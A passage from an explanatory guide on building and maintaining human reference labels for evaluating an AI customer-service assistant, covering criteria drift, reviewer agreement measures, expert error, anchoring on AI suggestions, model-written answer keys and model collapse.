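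The guide suggests starting with about 30 examples and continuing until no new kinds of failure appear. For the company's assistant, 30 random replies would contain between two and three errors on average, with about an 8% chance of containing none. That is too few errors for reviewers to refine a definition of "wrong". The company would do better to try its draft definition on 30 flagged replies and 30 unflagged ones, which should include about 20 errors. This selection is biased, but that does no harm as long as nobody uses the batch to estimate an error rate.

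Judges should reach their first verdicts separately. In *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings*, four medical students each annotated one patient's record, then met to compare their work and update the guidelines. They then annotated the same 40 records, and a resident physician reviewed their disagreements. If they had discussed each record before annotating it, their agreement would have shown little about whether the guidelines were clear.

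### Criteria drift

People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading changes their criteria. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this problem "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*

The researchers observed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automated checks. A language model suggests criteria and writes several candidate checks for each, as code or as instructions for another model. Meanwhile, the user grades outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those grades.

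Nine practitioners who had built products with language models tried it. The standard task used 100 tweets. A model had extracted up to three well-known entities from each tweet and described each entity in a sentence. Participants had up to 40 minutes to assemble a set of checks while thinking aloud. Seven began by choosing criteria, and two began by grading five to ten outputs.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, began by failing any output that included an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet had said "#Nike". Several went back to change earlier grades, while one twice failed an output that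 seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

Nine people working on a single task can show that drift happens, but not how common or large it is. Shankar and colleagues argue that more time wouldn't end it, because people's criteria respond to what the model produces. That's plausible, but no participant graded for long enough to test it. Lohr, Modersohn and colleagues report in *An Evolutionary Approach to the Annotation of Discharge Summaries* that marking diagnoses and symptoms in about 1,000 German hospital letters also required them to keep revising their guidelines.

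A reviewer who adds a criterion has usually learned something, but one who relaxes a criterion may be getting used to the assistant's faults. For example, a reviewer who has seen the assistant omit that sale items can't be returned fifty times may stop minding the omission. The company should relax a criterion only for a reason that would have made sense before anyone saw the assistant's replies.

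Reviewers' judgments drift less on questions that a document can answer. For example, the return period is 14 days no matter how many replies a reviewer has read. Drift is more of a problem on questions such as whether a reply is complete enough.

Suppose that after judging 300 of 1,000 replies, the reviewer decides that a reply is wrong if it leaves out a condition the customer needs to know, such as keeping the packaging. Under this rule, 80 of the 1,000 replies are wrong, including 24 of the first 300. Six of those 24 are omissions that the reviewer marked as correct before the rule changed. If the reviewer doesn't recheck the first 300 replies, the results will show 18 errors among them, or 6%, and 56 among the other 700, or 8%. The assistant will seem to have got worse, even though only the rule changed.

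Early verdicts are therefore provisional, and the reviewer should recheck them once the criteria settle. If a rule gets stricter, only passes can change, so the reviewer can skip the 18 replies that failed and reread the 282 that passed, or only those about returns. If it gets looser, only the 18 failures need rereading. Shuffling the replies beforehand also helps, because it keeps a change of rule from coinciding with a change in what customers were asking.

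### Measuring agreement

The company tests whether the rules are clear by having two reviewers judge the same replies separately and measuring how often they agree. Suppose each reads all 1,000 replies and marks 80 as wrong.

| | B: wrong | B: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| A: right | 50 | 870 | 920 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The two reviewers give the same verdict on 900 of the 1,000 replies, so their raw agreement is 90%. Careless reviewers could agree almost as often. If each had marked 80 replies "wrong" at random and the rest "right", they would both say "wrong" on 0.08 × 0.08 of the replies and both say "right" on 0.92 × 0.92, which adds up to about 85%.

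Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the form given by *Improving Human-Labeled Data through Dynamic Automatic Conflict Resolution* (2020), it subtracts the agreement expected by chance, Pr(e), from the observed agreement, Pr(a), and divides by the most that judges could gain over chance:

κ = (Pr(a) − Pr(e)) ÷ (1 − Pr(e)) = (0.90 − 0.853) ÷ (1 − 0.853) ≈ 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would have a kappa of 0. These reviewers are much closer to chance than you would expect from their 90% agreement.

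Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha calculates the expected disagreement by pooling everyone's verdicts. Of the 2,000 verdicts, 160 are "wrong", so two verdicts drawn at random differ about 14.7% of the time. The reviewers actually disagree on 10% of replies, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.147, which is again about 0.32. The two measures give nearly the same result in a simple case like this. Alpha's advantage is that it works with any number of judges, even if some have skipped items, and can count some disagreements as worse than others.

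Both measures fall when one label dominates, even if the reviewers agree just as often. If half of the replies were wrong, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. *Annotator Reliability & Label Noise* (2025), a set of lecture slides, warns of this effect on kappa and recommends reporting how often judges used each label and how well they agreed on each. Although the low kappa is partly the result of the assistant being good, it still matters because the company mainly wants the reviewers to identify wrong replies, and they agreed on only 30 of the 130 that either marked wrong.

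Reviewers, like automated judges, can agree and still be wrong, so even a high kappa doesn't show that their judgments are correct. Neither measure accounts for the judges' expertise.

How much agreement the company needs depends on what it wants to know. Researchers who evaluate search engines have observed that assessors often disagree about which documents are relevant, yet one assessor's judgments work about as well as another's for deciding which engine is better. Reviewers with moderate agreement may similarly be good enough for choosing between two versions of the assistant, but the company shouldn't rely on them to determine whether the assistant's error rate is 8% or 6%.

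### What the news experts agreed about

Goldfarb et al. and Wilde et al. describe this process in unusual detail. Both teams are from Forum AI, a company that builds evaluations based on expert judgment. The two papers report the same figures for the first four standards below, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

In both projects, domain experts who hadn't written the standards applied them separately to the same items. Goldfarb and colleagues aimed for an alpha of at least 0.67. When agreement was too low, senior experts looked for patterns in the disagreements and revised the standards or the instructions. The teams used the validation items, but not the test items, to adjust their automated judges.

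| What the experts judged | Alpha, validation items | Alpha, test items |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source cited (six categories) | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Whether an answer is politically neutral | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Which way a non-neutral answer leans | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Whether the evidence supports a factual claim | 0.47 | 0.39 |

Revising the guidelines seems to have helped. Wilde and colleagues report that alpha for the type of source rose from 0.74 under the initial guidelines to 0.82 under the revised ones. It was 0.83 on new items, so the increase is unlikely to be the result of the team fitting its rules to the items it was looking at.

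The agreement estimate for state control is imprecise because few sources in the test items were state-controlled. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.52 to 0.83, so the true agreement could easily be below the 0.67 threshold.

The experts agreed least about facts. Wilde and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to how strictly people applied the standard. One claim was that most countries openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two experts could find the same government statements and still disagree about whether they came from "most" countries. Defining "most" in the instructions would remove some of this disagreement, but no one writing instructions can anticipate every such word.

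The written standards contained information that capable models didn't supply by themselves. Goldfarb and colleagues asked two AI coding agents to devise their own ways of rating sources without seeing any expert labels. The agents' kappas with the experts for identifying bad sources were only 0.03 and 0.30, compared with 0.79 for a judge that used the expert standards. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the experts had also defined what counted as a bad source, and the agents never saw that definition. Still, a company that asks a model for "good" replies without writing down what it means by "good" puts the model in the same position.

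### Settling disagreements

In the example, reviewers A and B disagreed on 100 replies. A senior colleague can read those in a little over three hours. If 50 of them are wrong, there are 80 known wrong replies, including the 30 that both reviewers caught.

Before deciding each case, the colleague should find out why the reviewers differed. If one misread the reply, the other's verdict stands. If they looked at different versions of the returns policy, the company needs to fix the information it gives them. If they read the same rule differently, the rule needs rewriting, and earlier verdicts that relied on it need rechecking. *Interrater Disagreement Resolution* (Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti, 2021) presents a systematic procedure for reaching consensus, designed especially for projects that aim to build ground truth.

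Goldfarb and colleagues call the disagreements that remain "reasonable pluralism" and refer them to a larger group of experts, who take a majority vote if they can't agree. The vote produces a usable label but hides that informed people were divided. The researchers acknowledge this and plan to mark ambiguous cases. The company can keep each reviewer's original verdict beside the final one, so that it doesn't blame a later judge for missing an error that half its own experts would have let through.

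Settling disagreements doesn't correct mistakes that both reviewers made, so the senior colleague should also read a random sample of the 870 replies that both passed.

Having two people read every item doubles the reading time. In *Natural language processing for the assessment of cardiovascular disease comorbidities*, physicians reviewed 1,000 clinical notes to train and test software that looks for conditions such as diabetes. One physician read each of the 800 training notes, two read each of the 200 test notes, and the pairs met to resolve their differences. With the same split, the company's 1,000 replies would take 40 hours to read instead of 67.

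The physicians' kappas on the test notes ranged from 0.96 to 1.00. They had two hours of training and feedback on their first 15 notes, and they were looking for well-defined diagnoses. A company whose reviewers must judge whether a reply is complete shouldn't expect agreement that high.

### What each record holds

A bare verdict soon becomes useless. The record for the reply about shoes might look like this:

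| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | "How long do I have to return a pair of shoes?" |
| Context | Online order, delivered 2 October; returns policy of 1 September |
| Output | "You have 30 days." |
| Verdict | Wrong |
| Reason | The policy allows 14 days |
| Judge | Reviewer A; reviewer B agreed |
| Rules in force | Version 2 |

The reason lets someone else check the verdict. Huang and colleagues used the evidence stored in SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, to investigate 29 cases in which their AI fact-checker disagreed with the dataset's label. In 12 of them, the stored evidence didn't support the label. Disagreements were much harder to settle in two other datasets, which stored no reasons for their labels. When a reason contains the correct answer, as it does here, it also gives the company a reference answer.

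The context and reason recorded with each verdict help when facts change. If the company extends the return period to 30 days in January, it can search for every record that relies on the 14-day policy. The assistant's October reply was wrong when it was given, so the old verdict should stay in the history, but nobody should use it to mark new replies.

The version number shows which rules a judge was following. The two Forum AI papers illustrate why one is needed. Wilde and colleagues include Al Jazeera among their examples of state-controlled news outlets, while Goldfarb and colleagues don't include it in theirs. This may mean nothing, since neither list is presented as complete. But a reader can't tell whether the rule changed between the papers, which anyone combining their verdicts would need to know.

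### Filling the gaps

A first round covers only what customers happened to ask. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 questions were about gift cards and the assistant got five of them wrong, which matches the failure rate of 1 in 200 across all questions assumed earlier. The estimated error rate for gift cards is 25%, plus or minus about 19 percentage points. The company has only this rough estimate for gift cards, and no estimate for topics that nobody asked about, such as Christmas returns.

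One remedy is to divide the subject into groups, or strata, and add cases to any group that has too few. The practitioner's guide defines its groups by the product's features, the situation and the type of user, so one group might be new customers asking about an order that doesn't exist. A language model can write the missing questions, which the company then puts to its real assistant, though the guide says invented questions aren't as good as real ones. Wilde and colleagues combined 1,500 questions from real users with 750 from experts and 885 synthetic ones.

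Researchers can also search existing records for rare cases. *Clinical entity augmented retrieval for clinical information extraction* used diagnosis codes and text searches to find notes likely to mention the target conditions, because most of the notes would otherwise have been negative. Wilde and colleagues likewise made sure that 20% of their factual test claims were unsupported, because supported claims were far more common.

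The engineering team with the manufacturer's technical documents used pooling, a method from search evaluation, particularly from TREC (the Text REtrieval Conference). At TREC, many research groups test their search systems on the same queries, and assessors judge the combined top results.

The company could put its gift-card questions to several models and have reviewers judge every distinct answer. The verdicts would then cover mistakes that the present assistant doesn't make but its replacement might. The pooled answers may not include the correct one, so reviewers should also write it down.

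Whichever method the company uses, it must mark the added cases. Suppose it adds 100 more gift-card questions and the assistant gets 25 of them wrong. The set now holds 1,100 replies with 105 errors, an apparent error rate of 9.5%. Nothing about the assistant has changed. To recover the true rate, the company weights each group by its share of real traffic, which is 2% for gift cards and 98% for everything else:

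0.02 × 30/120 + 0.98 × 75/980 = 0.005 + 0.075 = 8%

The additions have still cut the margin of error for gift cards from 19 points to about 8. But the calculation is possible only if each record shows whether it came from ordinary traffic or from a search for difficult cases.

### Dividing the set

The company then divides the reference set into three parts. The assistant uses the learning part, either in retraining or as stored examples. Staff use the tuning part to choose between alternatives, such as two sets of instructions for the automated judge. They keep the third part, the frozen set, out of learning and tuning and use it only for tests.

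Tuning a judge can produce misleading scores even when nobody trains it on the replies. For example, 20 versions of a judge might all have a true accuracy of 95% but make unrelated mistakes. If staff test each version on the same 200 replies, the highest score will average about 97.5% through luck alone. The version with that score would still average 95% on new replies.

A random split may leave too few errors in the frozen set. If the set holds 200 ordinary replies, about 16 of them will be wrong, and a judge that catches 12 of those will have an estimated sensitivity of 75%, give or take 21 points. The company could instead freeze 40 of its 80 wrong replies, which would narrow the margin to about 13 points. But the company would then have fewer mistakes to learn from, and it would again need to weight the results when estimating an error rate.

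Near-duplicates should all go in either the learning part or the frozen set. If 40 customers asked how long they have to return shoes and their questions are split between the two, the test partly measures whether the assistant remembers the answer. The frozen set should also exclude replies that reviewers used to work out the criteria, because people wrote the criteria while looking at those replies.

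The people who build the system shouldn't see the frozen verdicts. In the study of clinical notes, the software's designer didn't know how the physicians had judged the 200 test notes. Goldfarb and colleagues lock their core test questions before each evaluation and don't publish them, so AI companies can't prepare. Even a secret set gradually becomes less reliable if people keep making decisions based on its results.

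### When the experts are wrong

All of this treats human verdicts as the standard, but experts make mistakes. IBM researchers faced this problem when they developed Watson software to list a patient's medical problems from hospital records. *Automated Problem List Generation from Electronic Medical Records in IBM Watson* (Devarakonda and Tsou, 2015) reports that the software found 70% of the problems that medical experts had identified, and that 67% of the problems it listed were on the experts' lists. The other third were all false alarms only if the experts had missed nothing, which is hard to achieve when reading a long hospital record. *Ground Truth Creation for Complex Clinical NLP Tasks* (Liang, Tsou and Devarakonda, 2017) therefore proposes iterative vetting, which builds the standard through repeated rounds of checking instead of a single pass.

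Huang and colleagues measured how often specialists are wrong when they check claims in their own field. Each specialist wrote research questions in a field where they had published, and AI agents answered them with long reports. The specialists chose the three reports they felt most confident checking and judged a selection of claims from each. About a quarter of the claims they saw were hidden tests with known answers. Most of these tests contained an error the researchers had planted, for instance by swapping the findings of two papers. A few were narrow statements that the researchers had confirmed against their sources.

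Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, even though part of their pay depended on passing this test.

Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 contained a planted error, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists judged 87 claims correctly. Depending on how many of the 23 sound claims were among those, they caught between 64 and 87 of the planted errors and missed roughly a quarter to a half. That's a poor result, but it measures how well people find subtle mistakes in long technical reports. It doesn't imply that 40% of the verdicts in an ordinary reference set are wrong, especially if reviewers can check each reply against a one-page policy. The 15 test reports, at three per specialist, also suggest that only about five people took part.

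Huang and colleagues had marked the planted claims, so they could exclude them when they reported that 27.0% of claims were unsupported. Including them would have raised the figure to about 41%. Even 27.0% isn't the error rate for whole reports, because the researchers oversampled claims that looked likely to be wrong.

To improve the verdicts, the researchers used a procedure they call audit-then-score. An AI agent judges every claim in the current reference set. If it disagrees with a stored verdict, it must submit evidence, and a specialist decides whether that evidence is stronger than the existing reasons for the verdict. Accepted changes produce a new version of the set, and the agent receives its score only after that. The specialists knew that the agents could be wrong but didn't know how good each one was.

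After the initial unaided round, there were three rounds of auditing, with a stronger agent each time. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3% and finally 90.9%. The researchers' breakdown of the hidden claims, converted here from percentages into counts, matches the first audit:

| Specialist at first | Agent | Hidden claims | Right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
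| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists were fairly good at telling a sound challenge from a bad one. They accepted 32 of the 40 corrections they needed and wrongly gave way in four of 23 cases. But this kind of auditing can't catch a specialist's mistake when the agent repeats it, because nothing draws attention to it. All 16 such claims stayed wrong (bottom row).

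Rereading may account for some of the improvement. Specialists returned to the same claims over several rounds, always with an agent's argument to read, so the results don't show how much they would have improved by rereading the claims alone. The project took more than 400 expert-hours. The initial round accounted for about two-thirds of the expert time spent on the test set, so the later rounds added relatively little. In a replay of the data, auditing a random quarter of the disputes in each round raised accuracy to 76.2%, while auditing three-quarters raised it to 89.5%.

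### Fixed labels or revisable ones

These results strongly support letting people correct a reference set. If 9% of its verdicts are wrong and never corrected, a perfect judge can score only 91%, and a judge that copies the experts' mistakes will seem better. Correct verdicts can also become wrong when facts or policies change.

Fixed labels make scores comparable. If the assistant scores 92% in October and its replacement scores 94% in January, the difference means little if staff changed some of the verdicts in between. Goldfarb and colleagues fix their standards before they start adjusting the automated judge. After that, staff can change only the judge, to make it match the experts.

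Revising reference labels can pull them towards the machine's answers even when each decision seems reasonable. In the SciFact comparison, Huang and colleagues examined the 29 claims on which their fact-checker disagreed with the label, and estimated that its true accuracy was 94.7%, up from 84.6% before the review. They didn't examine the 159 claims on which the two matched, so they couldn't find errors that the fact-checker and the label shared. Reviewing only disagreements can raise the machine's score but can't lower it, which is a form of verification bias.

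Wilde and colleagues had senior fact-checkers review more than 200 claims that their automated judge had called false and their experts had called true. In 60% of them, the judge was either right or had found a meaningful ambiguity. The project's rules told experts to mark ambiguous claims as true, so in some of those cases the experts had followed the rules and the judge was wrong.

Whether revision helps depends on how good the set already is. Suppose the company's reference set contains ten wrong verdicts that the automated judge would get right, and the judge makes 50 mistakes where the set is correct. If reviewers respond to challenges as the specialists did in the first audit, they will accept eight of the ten good corrections and about nine of the 50 bad ones. That makes the set slightly worse, even though the judge's score rises. Huang and colleagues had far more to gain because they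 started with a much weaker set. Reviewers who have the returns policy open should be harder to mislead than specialists weighing scientific evidence, although anchoring, the pull of a suggested answer, affects experts too.

Huang and colleagues propose numbering each version of the set, publishing a log of changes and reporting every score with the version it refers to. They also propose continued testing against hidden claims with known answers, and a new review by specialists whenever revisions have changed more than 5% of the verdicts. Between those reviews, they intend to let AI agents do most of the auditing. In their tests, an agent auditing another agent's work did better than either alone. Two agents may still miss the same kind of error, and the hidden claims will expose this only if they include that kind of error.

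The company can follow most of this without much expense. It can accept a correction only when someone points to the policy or record that settles it, and have reviewers reread a random sample of undisputed verdicts alongside the disputed ones. It can also keep a copy of each version of the reference set and recalculate the old assistant's score after every revision, so that January's 94% and October's 92% are measured against the same verdicts.

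## What goes wrong when machine output is taken as the truth

Full review takes the company most of a working week, and there are three quicker ways to fill a reference set. The company can store the assistant's replies as correct without anyone reading them. It can show reviewers each reply with a machine-generated assessment and ask them to approve it. Or it can have another model label the replies. All three put some machine mistakes into the reference set, and the company then evaluates later systems against them.

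### What each shortcut does to the scores

Suppose the company scores a system by asking it the same 1,000 questions and comparing its answers with the stored ones. The original assistant answered 920 correctly, and a successor answers all 1,000 correctly.

| How the company filled the set | Original assistant's score | Perfect successor's score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers throughout | 92% | 100% |
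| Stored the replies unreviewed | 100% | 92% |
| Reviewers approved half of the errors | 96% | 96% |
| The automated judge labelled the replies | 91% | 95% |

If the company uses unreviewed replies as the reference set, the original assistant scores 100% even if every reply is wrong, because the company is comparing the assistant's replies with themselves. The perfect successor loses a mark wherever it corrects an error, so it scores 92%. A system that repeated all 80 errors and added 40 new ones would score higher, at 96%, with a true accuracy of 88%.

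In the third row, reviewers catch 40 of the 80 errors and write down the correct answers, but approve the other 40. The original assistant matches the reference set on its 920 correct replies and the 40 approved errors, so it scores 96%. The perfect successor matches on the 920 correct replies and the 40 corrected answers, so it also scores 96%, and the company sees no difference between the two.

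To generalise, let e be the original error rate and m the share of errors that reviewers approve:

original assistant's score = 1 − e(1 − m)

perfect successor's score = 1 − em

apparent improvement = e(1 − 2m)

Replacing the old system with a perfect one improves accuracy by e, the old system's error rate. If reviewers approve a quarter of the old system's errors, the company measures half of that improvement. If they approve more than half, the perfect system scores worse than the old one. Storing replies unreviewed has the same effect as approving every error (m = 1).

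The last row assumes that the judge supplies the correct answer whenever it rightly flags a reply. The judge is correct on 950 of the 1,000 replies, so a perfect system would match its answers on those 950 and score 95%.

### How people respond to suggestions

The 50% approval rate is invented, but researchers have measured how strongly suggestions affect reviewers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a preregistered experiment, recording their hypotheses in advance. Their 410 crowdworkers made more than 7,000 annotations on excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston. In the main part of the experiment, workers read 200 quotes about COVID-19 and chose from 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

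Some workers saw only the quote. Others also saw themes that GPT-4 had suggested, shown as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or as highlighted options on the form.

The suggestions saved no time. Workers averaged 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, but the assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain the difference. The assisted groups were more confident in their answers. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as everyone else, so they don't seem to have stopped paying attention.

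Seeing GPT-4's suggestions moved workers' labels much closer to the model's. The majority chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 suggested when they worked without seeing its suggestions, and 81–87% with the suggestions on the screen, even when workers knew that they came from AI.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels using F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's positive calls that are right, and recall is another name for sensitivity:

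F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The company's judge has a precision of 60/90 and a recall of 60/80, so its F1 is 0.71. A perfect score is 1.

GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of people working alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1, an open model, went from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The largest increase for a single theme was in health education and support, from 0.20 to 0.76. The models' labels were the same in both comparisons.

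Some of the increase could reflect better human labels. The themes are open to interpretation, unaided workers agreed with one another only poorly or moderately, and a suggestion may have reminded people of a theme they had overlooked. The experiment can't separate this effect from anchoring, and neither could a company that collected only assisted labels. Whichever explanation is right, anyone studying the conversations would reach different conclusions depending on which labels they used. Unaided workers found 4 quotes in which people based vaccine decisions on data, while workers who saw text suggestions found 19.

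Shared suggestions also increase agreement between reviewers. The five workers unanimously chose 8% of GPT-4's themes when working alone and 38% when the form highlighted them. If the company shows both of its reviewers the judge's flags, their kappa will probably rise even if neither has become more careful.

### Is it faster to verify?

Google's advice to web developers seems to contradict the timing result. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* recommends that a language model write the first labels and reasons and that experts correct them, because "It's faster to verify than create a judgment from scratch." The guide gives no evidence for this, but *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which suggested labels reduced annotation time.

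Verifying a suggested answer should save time when the answer takes much longer to produce than to confirm. For example, an expert who would otherwise search a 40-page contract benefits from a pointer to the right clause. But Schroeder's workers only had to read a short quote and tick boxes, so the suggestions gave them more to read.

The company's reviewers are in much the same position as those workers. They spend most of their two minutes per reply looking up the policy, and a suggested verdict saves that time only if they skip the lookup. It is better to have a model draft the written reasons after the reviewer has reached a verdict. The Chrome guide also suggests having an expert and a model label the same items, then comparing the results. This avoids anchoring if the expert doesn't see the model's labels first.

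### Tasks with a right answer

Anchoring might matter less when a question has a definite answer. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each person marked ten figures as correct or incorrect. An AI had supposedly extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them. They scored people on the last seven, four of which were wrong.

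People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When recognising an error required applying the task's rules, they caught only 31%, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so it can't show how many of these errors people would have made unaided. The pattern should still worry the company, because a reviewer can spot a garbled order number just by reading the reply, but has to apply the policy to notice that "You have 30 days" is wrong.

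About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey about AI a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical of AI judged the figures more accurately, mainly because they let fewer errors through. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no clear difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong.

Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These participants marked fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was no lower, at 68% compared with 66% for the other half. In a reference set, though, a missed error is usually worse, because a false alarm gives a second reader something to question. The company wants its reviewers to write down correct answers, so it should ask for one on every reply. That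 takes longer, but reviewers can then no longer save work by approving a reply.

### Experts and planted errors

Experts also let machine errors through. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos without seeing the judge's scores. They then saw its scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each one, and could revise their own. The researchers had secretly replaced some of the judge's scores with wrong ones that differed by at least two points. They excluded debatable cases, which left 26 planted errors.

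The experts objected to the planted errors 44% of the time and to the judge's sound scores 10% of the time. They objected to 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those that were off by four. The overall AUC was 0.77, which means that if you pick one planted error and one sound score at random, the experts' agreement will be lower for the planted error 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts can tell unreliable scores from reliable ones. That is true on average, but the experts did not object to more than half of the planted errors.

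These errors did little damage because the experts had already recorded their own scores, so a planted error could affect the results only if it led an expert to revise a score. The experts gave 312 ratings on the planted items and revised 21% of them. Of those revisions, 17% moved towards the planted score, or about 11 ratings. If the experts had been approving the judge's scores instead, every error they failed to notice would have gone into the record. The study had no group that worked this way, so it doesn't show how many errors such a group would have noticed.

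On the items without planted errors, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the judge's assessment. This improvement is partly circular, because the researcher who decided the reference scores had also read the judge's comments. Measured against the experts' own unaided consensus, the gain was 0.10 points or less. Some of that gain may come from taking a second look, as there was no comparison group that rescored the videos without AI. The experts also agreed with one another more. Dong and colleagues treat this as independent evidence that the judge helps, but people who have seen the same suggestion would agree more even if it were wrong.

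The study is also a good example of circular scoring. Dong and colleagues ran their judge on two models, Gemini and GPT, but the researcher who set the reference scores had used comments from only the Gemini version. The table gives each version's average error in points.

| | Reference scores set with the help of Gemini's comments | Experts' unaided consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini version | 0.55 | 0.85 |
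| GPT version | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The two versions are about equally close to what the experts thought on their own, but the Gemini version seems almost twice as accurate when measured against the AI-influenced scores. Part of that advantage may be real. In a video about meiosis, for example, the Gemini version flagged that the narrator had placed DNA replication in the wrong phase, an error that all 12 experts had accepted. But we can't tell from the influenced scores alone how much of the advantage comes from corrections like this one.

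Some published benchmarks have answers that began as machine drafts. *DermoGPT* (Ru, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how well models interpret images of skin conditions. Gemini drafted the 3,600 open-ended reference answers, dermatologists revised them line by line, and another Gemini model scored later answers against them. Dermatologists who worked without AI scored between 73 and 82 out of 100 on the four open-ended tasks. They may have lost the remaining points by making real mistakes or by leaving out details that the drafts happened to mention.

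Circularity doesn't seem to have helped Gemini 2.5 Flash much, since the model scored only 40 to 58. It may have helped DermoGPT, the researchers' own model, which was trained on other text that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote and beat Gemini by 8 and 19 points on the two reasoning tasks. Ru and colleagues kept the test images and answers out of DermoGPT's training data, but DermoGPT could still have learned to write like the answer key.

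### When another model writes the answer key

Having people judge documents is slow, so researchers who evaluate search engines have debated whether a model can do the labelling alone. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) raised the problem of circularity early on. If a model can reliably decide which documents are relevant, it could do the searching itself, and the test would only compare one search system with another.

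Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, developed this into a full argument. Soboroff works at the US standards institute that runs TREC. The argument goes like this:

1. A score against an answer key measures agreement with the key.
2. No system can agree with the key more than the key agrees with itself, so the key sets a ceiling.
3. A system that is better than the key must disagree with it somewhere, and it loses marks there.
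4. If a model wrote the key, any better model will therefore get less than full marks, and may score below the model that wrote it.

Soboroff accepts that human answer keys also set a ceiling. One reply is that a ceiling matters little to systems far below it. A key that is 95% accurate can usually show that a system with 85% accuracy is better than one with 70%. The available evidence supports both points. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that earlier research found model-made labels rank search systems reliably overall. The paper found that these rankings matched human ones less well as the comparison narrowed to the best systems, and some systems fell by up to 50 places. The labels also produced many "significant" differences between systems that human labels didn't support.

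More labels won't fix this if the labelling model keeps making the same kind of mistake. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Mackenzie, 2026) found that models consistently overrated passages that didn't answer the query, often with high confidence. The models' scores could also depend heavily on a passage's length and superficial wording.

A model from a different company may be less independent than you'd expect. When Schroeder and colleagues compared Llama's themes with GPT-4's, the average F1 was 0.62. When they compared the two models with people working alone, the scores were only 0.44 and 0.47.

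Soboroff allows an exception when the labelling model has information that the tested systems lack, such as human judgments on the same queries. By the same reasoning, a judge with the returns policy and order records has an advantage over an assistant that answers without them. This is one reason some deployments deliberately start from machine labels.

### How errors spread through training

A wrong label does more harm if the system also learns from it. In pseudo-labelling, developers train a model on a few human-labelled examples, have it label many more, and then train it on its own labels as if they were correct.

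Suppose the assistant gives "30 days" a probability of 60% and "14 days" a probability of 40%. It labels the question "30 days", and training on that label pushes the 60% towards 100%. The answer is still wrong, but the assistant is now more confident in it, so a filter that discards low-confidence answers is less likely to remove it. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) uses the term "confirmation bias" for a network's overfitting to its own incorrect labels.

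Taking machine output as the truth is riskiest at the start. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) reports that as human labels became scarcer, the accuracy of the model's own labels fell abruptly rather than steadily. Models also tend to produce the most wrong labels early in training. A company that starts with few human verdicts and trains on machine labels for everything else takes both risks.

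The 2019 researchers reduced the bias by including a minimum number of human-labelled examples in every training batch. They also used mixup, which blends pairs of examples and their labels to make the model less confident. Mixup alone could be insufficient when there were few human labels, so people still need to produce some.

Repeatedly training a model on its own output can also eliminate rare cases, even if every label is correct. Suppose one question in 1,000 is about returns from overseas, and the company trains each new version only on 1,000 exchanges that the previous version generated. The chance that a batch contains no overseas question is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Once the topic disappears, later versions have nothing to learn it from. If it survives, it faces a similar risk in the next round. The chance that it disappears within five rounds is about 73%.

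Shumailov and co-authors described this degradation, known as model collapse, in *Nature* in 2024. Gerstgrasser and co-authors replied the same year that the result depends on replacing the old data in each round. If developers add the generated data to the original human data instead, the errors stay bounded. In the example, the original overseas question would remain in the training set, so the topic couldn't vanish. Developers can therefore avoid collapse fairly easily, but keeping old data doesn't correct it, so a "30 days" reply stored as correct would remain too.

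### How errors spread through an agent's memory

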